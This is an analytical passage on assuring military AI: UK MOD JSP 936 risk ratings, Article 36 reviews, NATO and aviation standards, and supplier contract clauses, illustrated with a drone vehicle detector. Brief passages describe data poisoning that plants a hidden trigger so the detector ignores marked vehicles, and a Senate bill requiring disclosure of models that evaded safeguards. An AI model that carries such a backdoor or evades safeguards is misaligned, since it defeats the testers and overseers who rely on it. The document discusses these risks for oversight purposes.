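Teams assess the ethical risk at the start of a project and again whenever a change in its scope or outputs could alter the risk. The rating combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The MOD sets the level of approval by residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the mitigations are "in place and working as intended". The last column of the table shows how different uses of the same vehicle detector might be rated.

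| Residual rating | Who approves | Possible use of the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself (here the Army), which can delegate to its ordinary business processes | An analyst checks every box and searches the rest of the screen |
| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee for joint requirements or the one for investment | The boxes go to an artillery unit, where an officer approves each target |
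| Severe or critical | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the MOD's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception | A munition attacks whatever the model labels a tank |

The ratings in the last column are guesses, because the framework for assigning them is in Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not generally available to the public. Outsiders therefore can't tell what separates a moderate risk from a major one. Some related guidance is public, including the Defence AI Centre's handbook and a set of playing cards that prompt developers to discuss ethics.

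The risk rating can override the usual financial thresholds for approval. Software for a small drone might cost too little to need a central committee's review, but under JSP 936 it could still go to a minister if its risk is rated high enough.

Teams must refer two kinds of use to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the MOD's AI policy team, when the ethical risk "warrants top-level departmental ownership". These are AI in kinetic effects, meaning physical force such as a missile strike, and novel or contentious applications. On one reading, a weapon with a low residual risk rating would not have to be referred. It is also unclear whether a surveillance detector counts as AI in kinetic effects when gunners act on an analyst's reports.

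The MOD keeps no list of forbidden systems. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does, and it expects that developers could make most concepts acceptable with enough human control. This lets the policy cover unforeseen inventions, but it means the policy relies heavily on the risk rating. The MOD still requires teams to halt development or deployment when the ethical risks are unacceptable, and to withdraw a system that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

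### What falls outside the rules

JSP 936 covers AI that the MOD develops or buys for a specific defence need. Its examples include surveillance detectors like the drone's, tools that suggest courses of action to commanders, and language models in human resources. It excludes public search engines, predictive text on phones, and office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot when their output carries little risk. Users of excluded tools are still responsible for checking the output.

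The exclusion for office tools depends on how people use them. If a staff officer uses one to condense intelligence reports into a briefing, and a commander relies on that briefing to choose a route, the risk is no longer low. The rules could have an effect only if someone noticed the change. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the ministry, answering a freedom of information request, said it leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Staff are to disclose when they have used AI to produce a document, under JSP 936, whose own foreword carries such a notice. Without central records, it would be hard to tell how many other authors comply.

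### The Responsible AI Senior Officers

Each of the MOD's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Under JSP 936, this officer makes sure that every AI project in the organisation has suitable assurance, and that teams identify and manage the risks when they trade ethical concerns against military effectiveness. If a government laboratory built the detector and handed it to the Army, the Army's officer would have to understand and accept the risk of using it. The officer must also be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before the organisation uses it.

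Every year, each organisation's executive board sends the Second Permanent Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. The Second Permanent Secretary also approves the riskiest projects.

Parts of this process are unclear or optional. Project leaders must tell the officer about "medium or high risk" projects, but the rating scale has no levels with those names. The MOD recommends an ethics manager and independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects, but does not require either. The ethics manager can also hold another post, such as safety manager, if they are competent and independent enough.

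By October 2025, 17 organisations had appointed an officer, including the Army and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises their first statements, describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". The officers do not test or certify AI, and they are not responsible for assuring individual systems. An officer could truthfully report that the Army has a sound process for rating detectors without having seen any detector's test results. This is a sensible role for a senior leader, but it makes the annual statement mainly evidence about the organisation rather than its AI systems.

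### Exceptions and comparisons

The MOD lets projects tailor the rules when they cannot meet every requirement. Suppose the Army already owns an older detector and nobody recorded where its training images came from. The team cannot reconstruct the records, so it would have to assess the added risk, including the chance that an enemy planted some of the images, and manage it with the project's other risks. If the added risk raised the project's risk rating, a more senior approver would have to make the decision. Part 1 does not otherwise require anyone outside the project to agree to the departure from the rules, whereas the Pentagon's test manual does for programmes under oversight.

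The MOD uses the term "assurance risk" for the chance that the assurance process is inadequate, for example because requirements are imprecise or the AI's behaviour is unpredictable. Where this risk is too high, teams must not use AI at all, even with tailored assurance, though the MOD sets no threshold.

Under section 9 of JSP 936, teams can also justify a system by arguing that it carries no more risk than the people or older technology it replaces. The MOD gives route planning as an example. This test is reasonable, because demanding perfection from the AI could keep a worse method in service. Teams must also consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable, so matching a poor human record may not be enough.

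But two methods with the same average error rate can carry different risks. Suppose three drones fly over a tank in turn, each with its own analyst, and each analyst misses 20% of tanks. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the tank 0.8% of the time. Three copies of one model with the same miss rate could all miss it 20% of the time. The comparison should therefore cover the whole operation, including how often the army will use the AI. If automated planning leads the army to send out ten times as many convoys, the same risk per route means ten times as many failures.

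### The legal review of new weapons

A weapon also needs a legal review, whatever its ethical rating. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, requires member states, including Britain, to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

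Military lawyers at the MOD's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the UK's legal reviews of weapons. They check whether a treaty bans or restricts a weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering or severe and lasting environmental damage, and whether forces can aim it at military targets without striking civilians indiscriminately. States do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely see the reasoning.

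Lawyers can judge an artillery shell's discrimination largely from its accuracy and blast radius. For a munition guided by the vehicle detector, they would need to know how often, and where, the detector mistakes a tractor for a tank. The drone's specification allows two false alarms per flying hour, which an analyst can dismiss, but in the munition each one could lead to an attack on a farmer. The lawyers therefore depend on the testers, and their conclusion covers only the conditions tested. They might approve the munition for open desert but reject it for villages, and engineers would then have to write that limit into the ODD.

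Retraining complicates the Article 36 review, because Article 36 has no rule for how much a model must change before it counts as a new weapon. A version retrained to recognise tanks fitted with cages might also attack more tractors, so a cautious ministry would repeat the review whenever tests showed a material change in the model's errors.

It is less clear whether the surveillance version needs a review, because lawyers disagree about how far "means or method of warfare", a broader term than "weapon", covers software that only informs a decision. The MOD would still require legal advice at the start of the project, as it does for every AI project. A favourable review does not make every later attack lawful, since commanders still have to judge each target.

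### The first two years

In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence said its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage". More than half of its organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a few had dedicated AI centres. A minority reported not yet using AI. The biggest problem across all the organisations' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. The ministry had also not finished turning the policy into practical guidance for particular uses.

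The ministry concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. It based this conclusion on the organisations' own statements, and the published summary has no figures to check it against. The summary omits how many systems received each rating, how many cases went to ministers, and whether anyone refused approval.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow worked through the requirements of Part 1 of JSP 936 in what they call a structured interpretive review. They grouped the practical difficulties into eight areas, including whether evidence and argument are adequate, how people interact with AI, and ethics. According to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, a summary by the aggregator PulseAugur, they concluded that the directive provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, more guidance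 and stronger organisations to work. A review of this kind can find requirements that are hard to carry out, but it cannot measure how often real projects fail to meet them. However, the officers, who had seen actual projects, described much the same gaps in guidance and skills.

### If the mitigations fail

The MOD has a good reason to rate residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards. Most weapons are extremely dangerous without safeguards, so if ratings ignored them, nearly all weapons would have to go to the Second Permanent Secretary, and teams would get no credit for making a system safer.

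The weakness is that the rating assumes the mitigations work. Suppose the detector's team lists the analyst as a mitigation. On the figures used earlier for the human tests, the unit misses 2% of vehicles if analysts keep searching carefully and 14.5% if they stop. A rating that assumes the mitigation works would use the 2%. But if there is a one-in-five chance that analysts will stop searching, the expected miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 14.5%, or 4.5%, more than twice as high.

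A team's estimate of how well its mitigations work also determines who reviews that estimate, because the risk rating sets the level of approval. If the team is too optimistic, the project gets a low rating and the decision stays inside the team's own organisation, where colleagues may share its optimism. The MOD could reduce this problem by asking for a second rating that assumes the most important mitigation has failed. The higher of the two ratings would set the level of approval until the team had tested the mitigation with ordinary users.

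### When the approver wants the system

When the risk is rated minor or moderate, the Army itself can approve a detector it wants. One argument for this is that commanders who would have to fight without the detector have a reason to take its benefits seriously, while outside officials could refuse everything with little consequence for themselves. But the same commanders may be under pressure to accept an optimistic estimate of the risk.

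Referring a decision to more senior officials does not remove the pressure to adopt AI quickly. In June, the Defence Secretary, the head of the armed forces and the Permanent Secretary wrote to all Ministry of Defence staff that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries (*Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). They called for a "cultural shift to move away from scepticism" and promised AI objectives for all civil servants. The Second Permanent Secretary, who approves the riskiest projects, ranks below the Permanent Secretary. In October, Cole and Wilkinson wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new government had since committed even more strongly to these ambitions.

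JSP 936 creates no regulator for AI comparable to the Military Aviation Authority. The MOD has an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which includes outside critics and had met ten times by October 2025, but it advises on policy and does not approve systems. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) writes that secrecy and reliance on private contractors raise concerns about human control. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the pressure to adopt AI has affected any particular approval.

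The MOD promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. No revised version appears to be public as of early December 2026, although the June letter included a commitment to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI.

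## NATO's certification standard and other standards in progress

If the British Army approves the drone detector, that approval counts only in Britain. The Swedish army would have to start again, and it could easily misread the British evidence. For example, the MOD's AI policy uses "test data" to mean the images developers use to check progress, whereas most engineers use it to mean images held back until the end. A shared standard would give every ally the same definitions and checks, described precisely enough for another team to repeat the checks and get the same result. Each ally could then accept some of another's evidence instead of producing its own.

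### Processes, products and organisations

| What the standard covers | What an assessor would check for the detector | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A process | Whether the developers followed set steps, such as recording where each image came from | The finished model may miss too many vehicles |
| A product | Whether the finished detector finds 90% of vehicles on a fixed set of test flights | The flights may not resemble the mission |
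| An organisation | Whether the company has trained staff, audits and a way of handling faults | A well-run company can build a poor detector |

Product standards give a buyer the most direct evidence, but they are hard to write for machine learning. Allies would have to agree on the test flights and then keep them secret from suppliers, who could otherwise train their models on them. Most of the standards in progress are process standards.

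### The standard that NATO began in 2023

In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy, which set out six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle, the closest of the six to assurance, calls for AI to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to undergo testing and assurance within them throughout its life, including through NATO or national certification procedures. No general procedure of that kind existed for machine learning at the time.

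A year later the ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member country, to turn the principles into something a project team could follow. On 7 February 2023 the board started work on a certification standard with concrete checks, notably on governability, traceability and reliability. NATO (2023) expected the standard to be complete by the end of that year.

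No public version of the standard seems to have appeared since. In May 2024, *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), by a NATO adviser, omitted the standard from a list of milestones and warned that the technology was outpacing the development of rules and standards. The MOD still described the standard as under development that November. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026), updated on 9 November, records the start of the work but not its completion.

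NATO may have finished the standard and kept it internal, as it did with a related document. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director for responsible AI, said the Pentagon and NATO had jointly adapted an American toolkit, essentially an interactive checklist, to NATO's principles. He told Breaking Defense that the NATO version was not public (*Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*). An unpublished checklist can still help NATO staff, but suppliers can't design to it and outsiders can't judge how demanding it is.

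Even a finished standard would bind few buyers. Under the board's founding text, NATO's own bodies must comply with it "once issued", but member countries can choose whether to use it. NATO owns little equipment beyond a few surveillance aircraft, so the standard would not be mandatory for most of the AI that allied forces buy. The founding text also specifies a process standard, so a certificate would show how a team worked but not how well its system performs, such as how many tanks a detector finds.

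### Self-assessment and outside certification

Under the same text, project leaders periodically assess their own work against the six principles. The board's listed functions are to write toolkits, guide NATO's bodies and advise allies, and do not include inspecting systems or issuing certificates. Unless NATO has since appointed someone else to do this, a project could follow the "certification standard" without anyone outside the project certifying its system.

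Suppose a team has to state on a checklist whether the detector's test images are separate from its training images. If the team split its video frames at random, it would answer yes in good faith, because no frame is in both sets. An outside assessor could ask for the flight number of every frame and find that both sets contain frames from the same flights. The team could have checked this too, but it had no reason to because it thought the split was sound.

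Self-assessment is cheap and can start long before there is a system to certify. It is probably enough for a tool that sorts NATO's post, but it is weaker for a system that commanders will rely on, because the people filling in the form want the project to continue. NATO has told the board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly, which makes compulsory outside inspection less likely.

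### Test ranges and promises to test

NATO has published more about test centres than about standards. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO planned an alliance-wide "landscape" for TEVV that would use the test centres linked to DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups. DIANA's network had 182 of these centres by then. The strategy also called for a baseline of best practice in testing and certifying AI, which was still only groundwork for a standard that NATO had meant to finish seven months earlier.

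In June 2025 six members agreed to set up a network of NATO Innovation Ranges. The range in Latvia, which specialises in uncrewed systems, began its first TEVV campaign in March 2026, but NATO's timeline gives no results from the campaign. Allied leaders have also endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months, partly by creating "NATO standards of approval that build trust".

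A new marketplace for counter-drone equipment is supposed to ensure that the systems on sale are "NATO-tested". That label could save countries with small armies a lot of work, but only if NATO publishes the test conditions and scores with it. A system that missed half the drones in its trial would still qualify for the label unless the label also requires a minimum score.

A wider group of states has made a general promise to test military AI. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed that military AI should have well-defined uses and undergo rigorous testing and assurance within those uses throughout its life. If systems keep learning or updating, states should also check that critical safety features have not degraded,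 for example by monitoring them. The first commitment is very close to NATO's reliability principle but omits its reference to certification.

The declaration is not legally binding. It sets no test method or pass mark, and nobody checks whether a state does what it promised. An official might find it useful when someone wants to skip a programme's testing altogether, but it would not help them decide how many test flights are enough.

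### The draft standard for aircraft

The most detailed standard in development for learned components comes from civil aviation. SAE International's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 have worked on it jointly since 2019, as ARP6983 and ED-324. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to ground-based air traffic equipment.

Engineers often draw ordinary software development as a V, which runs down from the requirements to the code, then back up through tests of each part to tests of the whole. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the draft adds a V for the learning before this one, making a W. In the first V, the team sets requirements for the model, gathers data, and trains and verifies the model. In the second, engineers build the trained model into the aircraft's software and hardware under existing standards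 such as DO-178C.

The team has to check that moving the model between the two hasn't degraded its performance, for example after compressing the detector to fit on the drone. Tests of individual software components can't establish this, so engineers have to check it in the integrated system.

The draft treats the model and the data processing around it as one unit, the "machine learning constituent". For the detector, this unit would include the code that resizes each video frame. This is sensible, because a resizing error can ruin the output of a good model.

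The draft also has rules for the quality, collection and preparation of data, and for dividing it into training, validation and test sets. The team must verify both the datasets and the model against their requirements. The Airbus engineers applied this process when they turned the refuelling camera's operating conditions into quotas of images. The US civil regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), similarly expects data to cover all valid inputs, and it treats any output a model gives outside its ODD as unintended behaviour.

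The first issue stops at level C and excludes models that keep learning in service. It also leaves out information security and human factors, according to SAE International and EUROCAE. The committee is preparing separate reports on both. For the drone detector, these two omissions matter more than the limit on levels, because a supplier could comply fully without showing that the model resists poisoned data or that analysts keep searching the ground outside the boxes it draws.

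The committee has repeatedly missed its target dates. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August the target was June 2026, and the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE now gives a date of 31 December 2026, and the committee is due to meet on 7 December. Supporting material, including a study of what reinforcement learning would need, is due in mid-2027.

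The title has also changed, from a "process standard" to "development and assurance considerations". DO-178C also has "considerations" in its title, so the change need not mean that the document will be weaker.

Once published, the standard would have legal effect only if civil regulators accepted it as a means of compliance, which is an agreed way to satisfy their rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both main regulators have reservations. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worries that the standard will come too late for its rule-making. The FAA objects that the standard concentrates on how people develop a model and not enough on the trained model itself. It wants evidence such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

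Neither regulator has waited. EASA has proposed its own detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications, starting with a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a function at level D, the second lowest, because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. The company submitted the network's design, ODD, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a way of showing compliance for that function. This is a precedent, but a buyer can learn little from it about a model that has to recognise tanks, because engineers can work out the correct altitude by other means.

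### Functional safety on the ground

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, as when a sensor stops a robot vehicle because someone has walked in front of it. International work on AI in such equipment began with the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The report distinguishes between AI that performs the safety function, an ordinary safety function that guards against faulty AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. A learned model that spots pedestrians is an example of the first, and a bumper switch that stops the vehicle whatever the model does is an example of the second.

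That report describes risks and methods but sets no requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, its successor, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements that suppliers would apply together with existing functional safety standards. It was still unfinished in spring 2026. The comment period on the draft of its third part, a set of worked examples, closed on 11 April. According to the British standards body BSI, the series also covers how security threats can affect safety, which the aviation draft leaves for later.

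For defence buyers, this work is most relevant to robot vehicles, munitions and machinery. Under Defence Standard 00-055, a British supplier can propose how to cover technology the standard does not yet address, and a finished TS 22440 would be an obvious candidate. It would help less with the drone detector, because when the detector misses a tank, no safety function has failed in the usual sense.

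### Military airworthiness rules for machine learning

Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has issued guidance on AI in aircraft, most recently in October 2025, but no binding AI-specific rules. Its regulatory notices "do not constitute Regulatory requirements" (MAA, 2025). A team that wants to use machine learning in a certified aircraft should still get the MAA's agreement. The team raises a "certification review item", a formal record of how it proposes to assure the AI, and can draw on the draft aviation standard. In practice, the MAA works case by case, much as the civil regulators do.

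For early uses, the Military Aviation Authority recommends models that stay fixed after training and work within a defined operational design domain (ODD), with conventionally built safety monitors around them. It expects systems that adapt in flight to bring "significant certification challenges".

The notice mainly covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. It would cover a model that steered the drone around trees, but it probably does not cover the vehicle detector, because the drone flies just as well when the detector fails. For smaller drones that do not need full certification, scrutiny depends largely on the risk to other people's lives. This protects villagers from a falling drone but does little for soldiers who rely on the drone's pictures.

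### Accepting an ally's evidence

Military regulators already accept some of each other's work on conventional aircraft. A list that the MAA (2026) updated in August covers the regulators Britain recognises in 13 countries, with the scope and expiry date of each recognition. Britain recognises Germany's regulator for certifying aircraft and overseeing maintenance organisations, but Norway's only for overseeing organisations that maintain aircraft and train technicians. Most recognitions last four or five years, after which Britain has to renew or extend them. NATO also recognises the British system as meeting NATO's airworthiness policy until December 2029.

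Recognition can be even narrower. For the F-35 fighter, the Italian Ministry of Defence (2026) lists a type certificate and its data sheet among the documents covered by its agreement with the US Air Force's airworthiness office, but it lists only recommendations, assessments and reports from the US Navy's office.

No entry on the British list mentions machine learning. Recognition is based on a judgement about a regulator as a whole, so it is weak evidence that the regulator can assess a learned component. Johnson hoped that aligned processes would eventually let the United States skip its own checks on a model that an ally had certified. That would save time, but the ally's certificate would have to come with detailed results.

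Suppose Sweden tests the drone detector on 103 vehicles, each from a separate flight, and it misses five, just few enough to support a 90% detection rate. Forty of the flights were over snow, which the British ODD excludes, so only 63 count for Britain. If all five misses were over snow, Britain can be 95% confident that the detector misses less than 5% of vehicles in the conditions its ODD covers. If none were, Britain can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 16% in those conditions. Sweden would issue the same certificate in both cases, so Britain would need to see the result of every flight.

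### Writing standards before the science is settled

An example from aviation is a good argument for waiting to set standards. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the code their tests have run, since a line that has never run could hide a fault. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage. If a committee had copied this measure into an early standard, suppliers would have been rewarded for worthless evidence.

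EASA may have acted too early in asking applicants for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are calculated limits on how much worse a model will do on new inputs than on the data used to develop it. A research project was still looking for practical ways to meet this objective when EASA set it. A supplier under pressure could produce a figure that satisfies an auditor but is of no use to a pilot. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of proposals for governments, goes further and recommends "caution, pause, and review" until states have more experience.

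Armed forces keep buying AI while committees are still working on the standards. The aviation committee has worked for seven years without publishing its main standard, and a buyer who waited for it would have had to go without machine learning or make up rules for each purchase. Unfinished standards have still been useful, since the Airbus engineers applied the aviation draft to military examples and the Military Aviation Authority refers applicants to it.

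The choice also depends on the part of the standard. Allies need no new science to agree on what "test data" means, to record where images came from, to split video by flight, or to report results separately for each condition. Common rules on these points would let Britain use the Swedish flights straight away. Bounds on generalisation and any claim that a learned model is fit for flight control depend on unsettled research, so the aviation committee was probably right to leave levels A and B out of the first issue of its standard.

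An early standard could still do harm if buyers treated a certificate of good record-keeping as proof that a detector works. NATO could reduce that risk by requiring every certificate to name the version tested and list the test conditions and results, including missed detections.

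## Contracts and the evidence suppliers must hand over

A buyer can write into the contract that the supplier must hand over the result of every test flight, without waiting for NATO to require it. Testers, safety engineers and approving officials all depend on things the supplier holds, such as the training images, the records of earlier tests and the model itself. After signing, the supplier owes only what the contract lists, and the buyer has to negotiate for anything the contract left out.

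For each item, the contract has to settle whether the buyer may inspect, test, keep or reuse it. One right does not imply another, so an army could own a working copy of the drone detector and still have no right to see the training images or to let another company retrain the model. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, conclude that British security agencies need industry's skills to keep up with AI, but may lose direct oversight of design and development when they outsource that work. Contract terms can restore some of that oversight.

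### Clauses for the drone detector

The wording in this table is invented, but reviewers in Britain and the United States recommend terms of these kinds.

| Clause | What it might say | Failure it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance measures | Detection and false-alarm rates for each combination of terrain and light, with the size of the test and the number of attempts | The supplier meets a vague target with a detector that fails in forest |
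| Access to data and models | The army may inspect the training images, labels and records of origin, and keep a copy of the parameters | Nobody can check whether the images came from the right camera or whether an enemy planted some |
| Unseen test data | The army chooses and holds the test images, and the supplier receives only the scores | The developers tune the model to the test |
| Incident reports | The supplier reports thefts, poisoned data and serious faults by a deadline, including faults other customers find | The army relies on a detector that its supplier knows is compromised |
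| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any new model, software library or hosting site | An update reaches the analyst before anyone has tested it |
| Right to retest | The army, or a company acting for it, may test any version at any time | Scores from an old version stand in for evidence about the new one |
| Reuse | The army may share outputs and test results with allies and hire another firm to retrain the model | The army cannot pool evidence or change supplier |
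| Continuity | A neutral third party holds copies of the data, parameters and settings | The supplier goes bankrupt and nobody can maintain the detector |

The performance clause should specify the number of test attempts, because passing is partly luck. A detector that finds just under 90% of vehicles has about a 5% chance of passing a test that allows up to five misses in 103 vehicles. If the supplier can take the test ten times on fresh vehicles and submit only the best result, the chance rises to about 39%.

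Some clauses are of little use without others. Notice of a new version helps the army only if the contract also lets the army test that version before using it, and the army can use that right only if it has the flights and staff for testing.

### Bought AI under JSP 936

Under section 8 of JSP 936, the MOD must have the same confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops itself. The MOD accepts that this can be harder than with ordinary software, and that its teams may need extra assurance capabilities of their own if a supplier's evidence falls short. Teams must also require suppliers to demonstrate their competence. A supplier of a safety-related model must show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and provide evidence for the safety argument.

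Suppliers that build on other people's software and data must give "compelling arguments" that doing so has not undermined confidence in the result. Suppose the detector's supplier started from a free vision model that a university had trained on internet photographs. The supplier could cite a good score on the army's own test flights, which is strong evidence about ordinary performance whatever the model's origins.

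Test results are weak evidence against sabotage. If someone had planted photographs that taught the model to ignore vehicles with a certain symbol on the roof, the detector would still pass every test that didn't include the symbol. The safest option might be to train a new model from scratch on images of known origin, which would cost far more. The MOD's rule on recording provenance also covers third-party data, so a supplier that started from the free model probably can't comply in full.

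The MOD says teams "must" have documented data and compelling arguments, but only that contract conditions "should" consider access to data and algorithms and clear ownership of data, models and tests. A project could therefore sign a contract that gives it no right to evidence it is required to have.

Secrecy can also affect the price, because a model developed with classified data must carry at least the same classification. A supplier that trains a model on the army's secret images can't sell that version to road authorities. The MOD also wants teams to check whether foreign export controls on data or models could stop Britain from modifying a system it has bought.

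### Model, data and system cards

The Defence AI Centre's *AI Practitioner's Handbook* (AIPH) gives suppliers more detail on the evidence the MOD expects. According to Whittaker, its process map lists recommended activities, the evidence each one needs and the official to consult when a problem is too big for the development team. The map covers project initiation, evidence gathering, testing, deployment and monitoring. Teams are supposed to repeat the process as risks change. Suppliers do not have to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, but they will need someone who can deal with the MOD's officer.

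The handbook's templates put much of the evidence on cards, short documents that teams keep up to date. A model card records one model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, and a data card records similar information about a dataset. A system card covers the complete system and its surroundings. For the drone, the model card might report 90% detection over farmland, and the data card might show that no images came from snow. Only the system card would show that the boxes reach the analyst's screen half a second after the video.

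A model card is the supplier's own account of its model, so its value depends on who checks it. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) describes a repository that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, built for models and their cards. Each card goes through technical and policy reviews. A defence buyer could get a similar check by making the cards a contract deliverable and keeping the right to test the claims in them.

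### Thirteen American purchases

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April report from the US Congress's audit office, shows what can happen when such terms are missing. The auditors examined 13 purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. They analysed 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved. Because they chose the purchases for variety, the review doesn't show how often problems occur.

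The Pentagon first funded Maven, its target-finding system, without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. Officials told GAO that this left them unable to hold suppliers to account for the work due each week. They are now adding performance requirements for the models before awarding follow-on contracts.

Maven's officials also struggled to decide which data and intellectual property rights they would need to keep later contracts competitive. They held a two-day meeting with legal, programme and contracting staff to discuss the wording, but still wanted more training afterwards. Later contracts have more specific terms on data ownership. The officials also reported awarding fairly small contracts to several suppliers and testing their products before committing to a larger purchase, which other buyers could copy.

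The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) lacked important rights in two purchases. One was a model that assessed disaster damage in aerial images, a task similar to the drone detector's. FEMA had not obtained certain data rights at the start, so it couldn't share the model's outputs with other federal and state bodies. An army with the same gap might be unable to pass detections to an ally. The other purchase was a tool that helped draft disaster plans. FEMA used an existing contract to save time, then found that the contract didn't let it require further testing from the supplier. Britain's new three-month lane could cause the same problem if teams reuse general terms to meet the deadline.

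Most of the contracts were for services, with the supplier providing AI outputs on a continuing basis. The buyer of a service may never hold a copy of the model, so it depends heavily on notice of changes and the right to retest. In April 2025 the White House budget office had advised agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the supplier cannot see and that closely resemble the data the system handles in use.

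None of the four agencies systematically recorded what it learned from these purchases, and officials said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that all four start collecting lessons, including good contract clauses, and they agreed. The intelligence agencies may get standard wording sooner. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), Congress has told their chief information officer to write model contract terms on AI data rights.

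### Two sets of proposals for Britain

The MOD's standard contract conditions deal with patents, designs and technical documents. CSIS points out that nobody designed them for training data, model parameters or test sets, and proposes new standard clauses that would set the MOD's rights over each. For contracts above a certain size, it also proposes:

- copies of the data, parameters and settings held by a neutral third party, an arrangement called escrow
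- step-in rights, which would let the MOD take over the work if the supplier fails
- a successor named in advance, and tools for moving the model to another provider
- minimum notice before a supplier withdraws a service or changes it materially
- disclosure of the models and components inside a system, and of the countries where it runs

CSIS also recommends training for procurement staff, a shared vocabulary for describing AI, and permanent funding for the AI Model Arena, where suppliers demonstrate their models on defence tasks. It wants the MOD to publish how much evidence each JSP 936 risk level requires, and to buy independent assurance separately from the system under test. CSIS bases its recommendations on published policy and research, and does not report reviewing any signed contracts. The contract clauses it proposes would address the problems that GAO found, but it gives no evidence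 of what they would cost or how many suppliers would accept them.

Karner and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre CETaS and Imperial College London, studied who could do the independent checking. They reviewed public documents and held 15 interview sessions with officials and companies between August and October 2025. Several interviewees called outside help critical because the MOD lacks the skills and resources to do all the work itself. But outside assessors often have limited access to training data and know little about how the forces will use a system. Without a certification scheme, buyers also struggle to tell good assessors from bad ones.

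Their proposals include worksheets listing the evidence a supplier must produce, certification of assessors, trials of outside assessors on low-risk systems, and multi-year partnerships. One official favoured having the government set thresholds, industry test against them and the government validate the results. The sample is small, and some of the companies interviewed may hope to sell assurance. Still, the finding about access matters for contracts, because if the army's right to inspect the detector does not extend to companies it hires, an outside assessor may see little more than the supplier's own cards.

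### Reporting duties for the largest suppliers

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed to make some of these duties law for the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the measure as a way to use the Pentagon's purchasing power before Congress agrees on general AI rules. The defence secretary would have 180 days to issue regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The companies would have to:

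- describe their security measures, who has access to their models' parameters, and past cases in which models evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt
- certify at least once every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of parameters, within 72 hours of discovery
- report material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material

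The threshold would probably cover companies like the four that signed Pentagon deals worth up to $200 million each in 2025. It probably wouldn't cover the drone detector's supplier, so the army would still need its own clause on incidents. The 90-day certificate covers what the company has disclosed, not how well its model works. A company that updated its model every two weeks could release about six versions between certificates.

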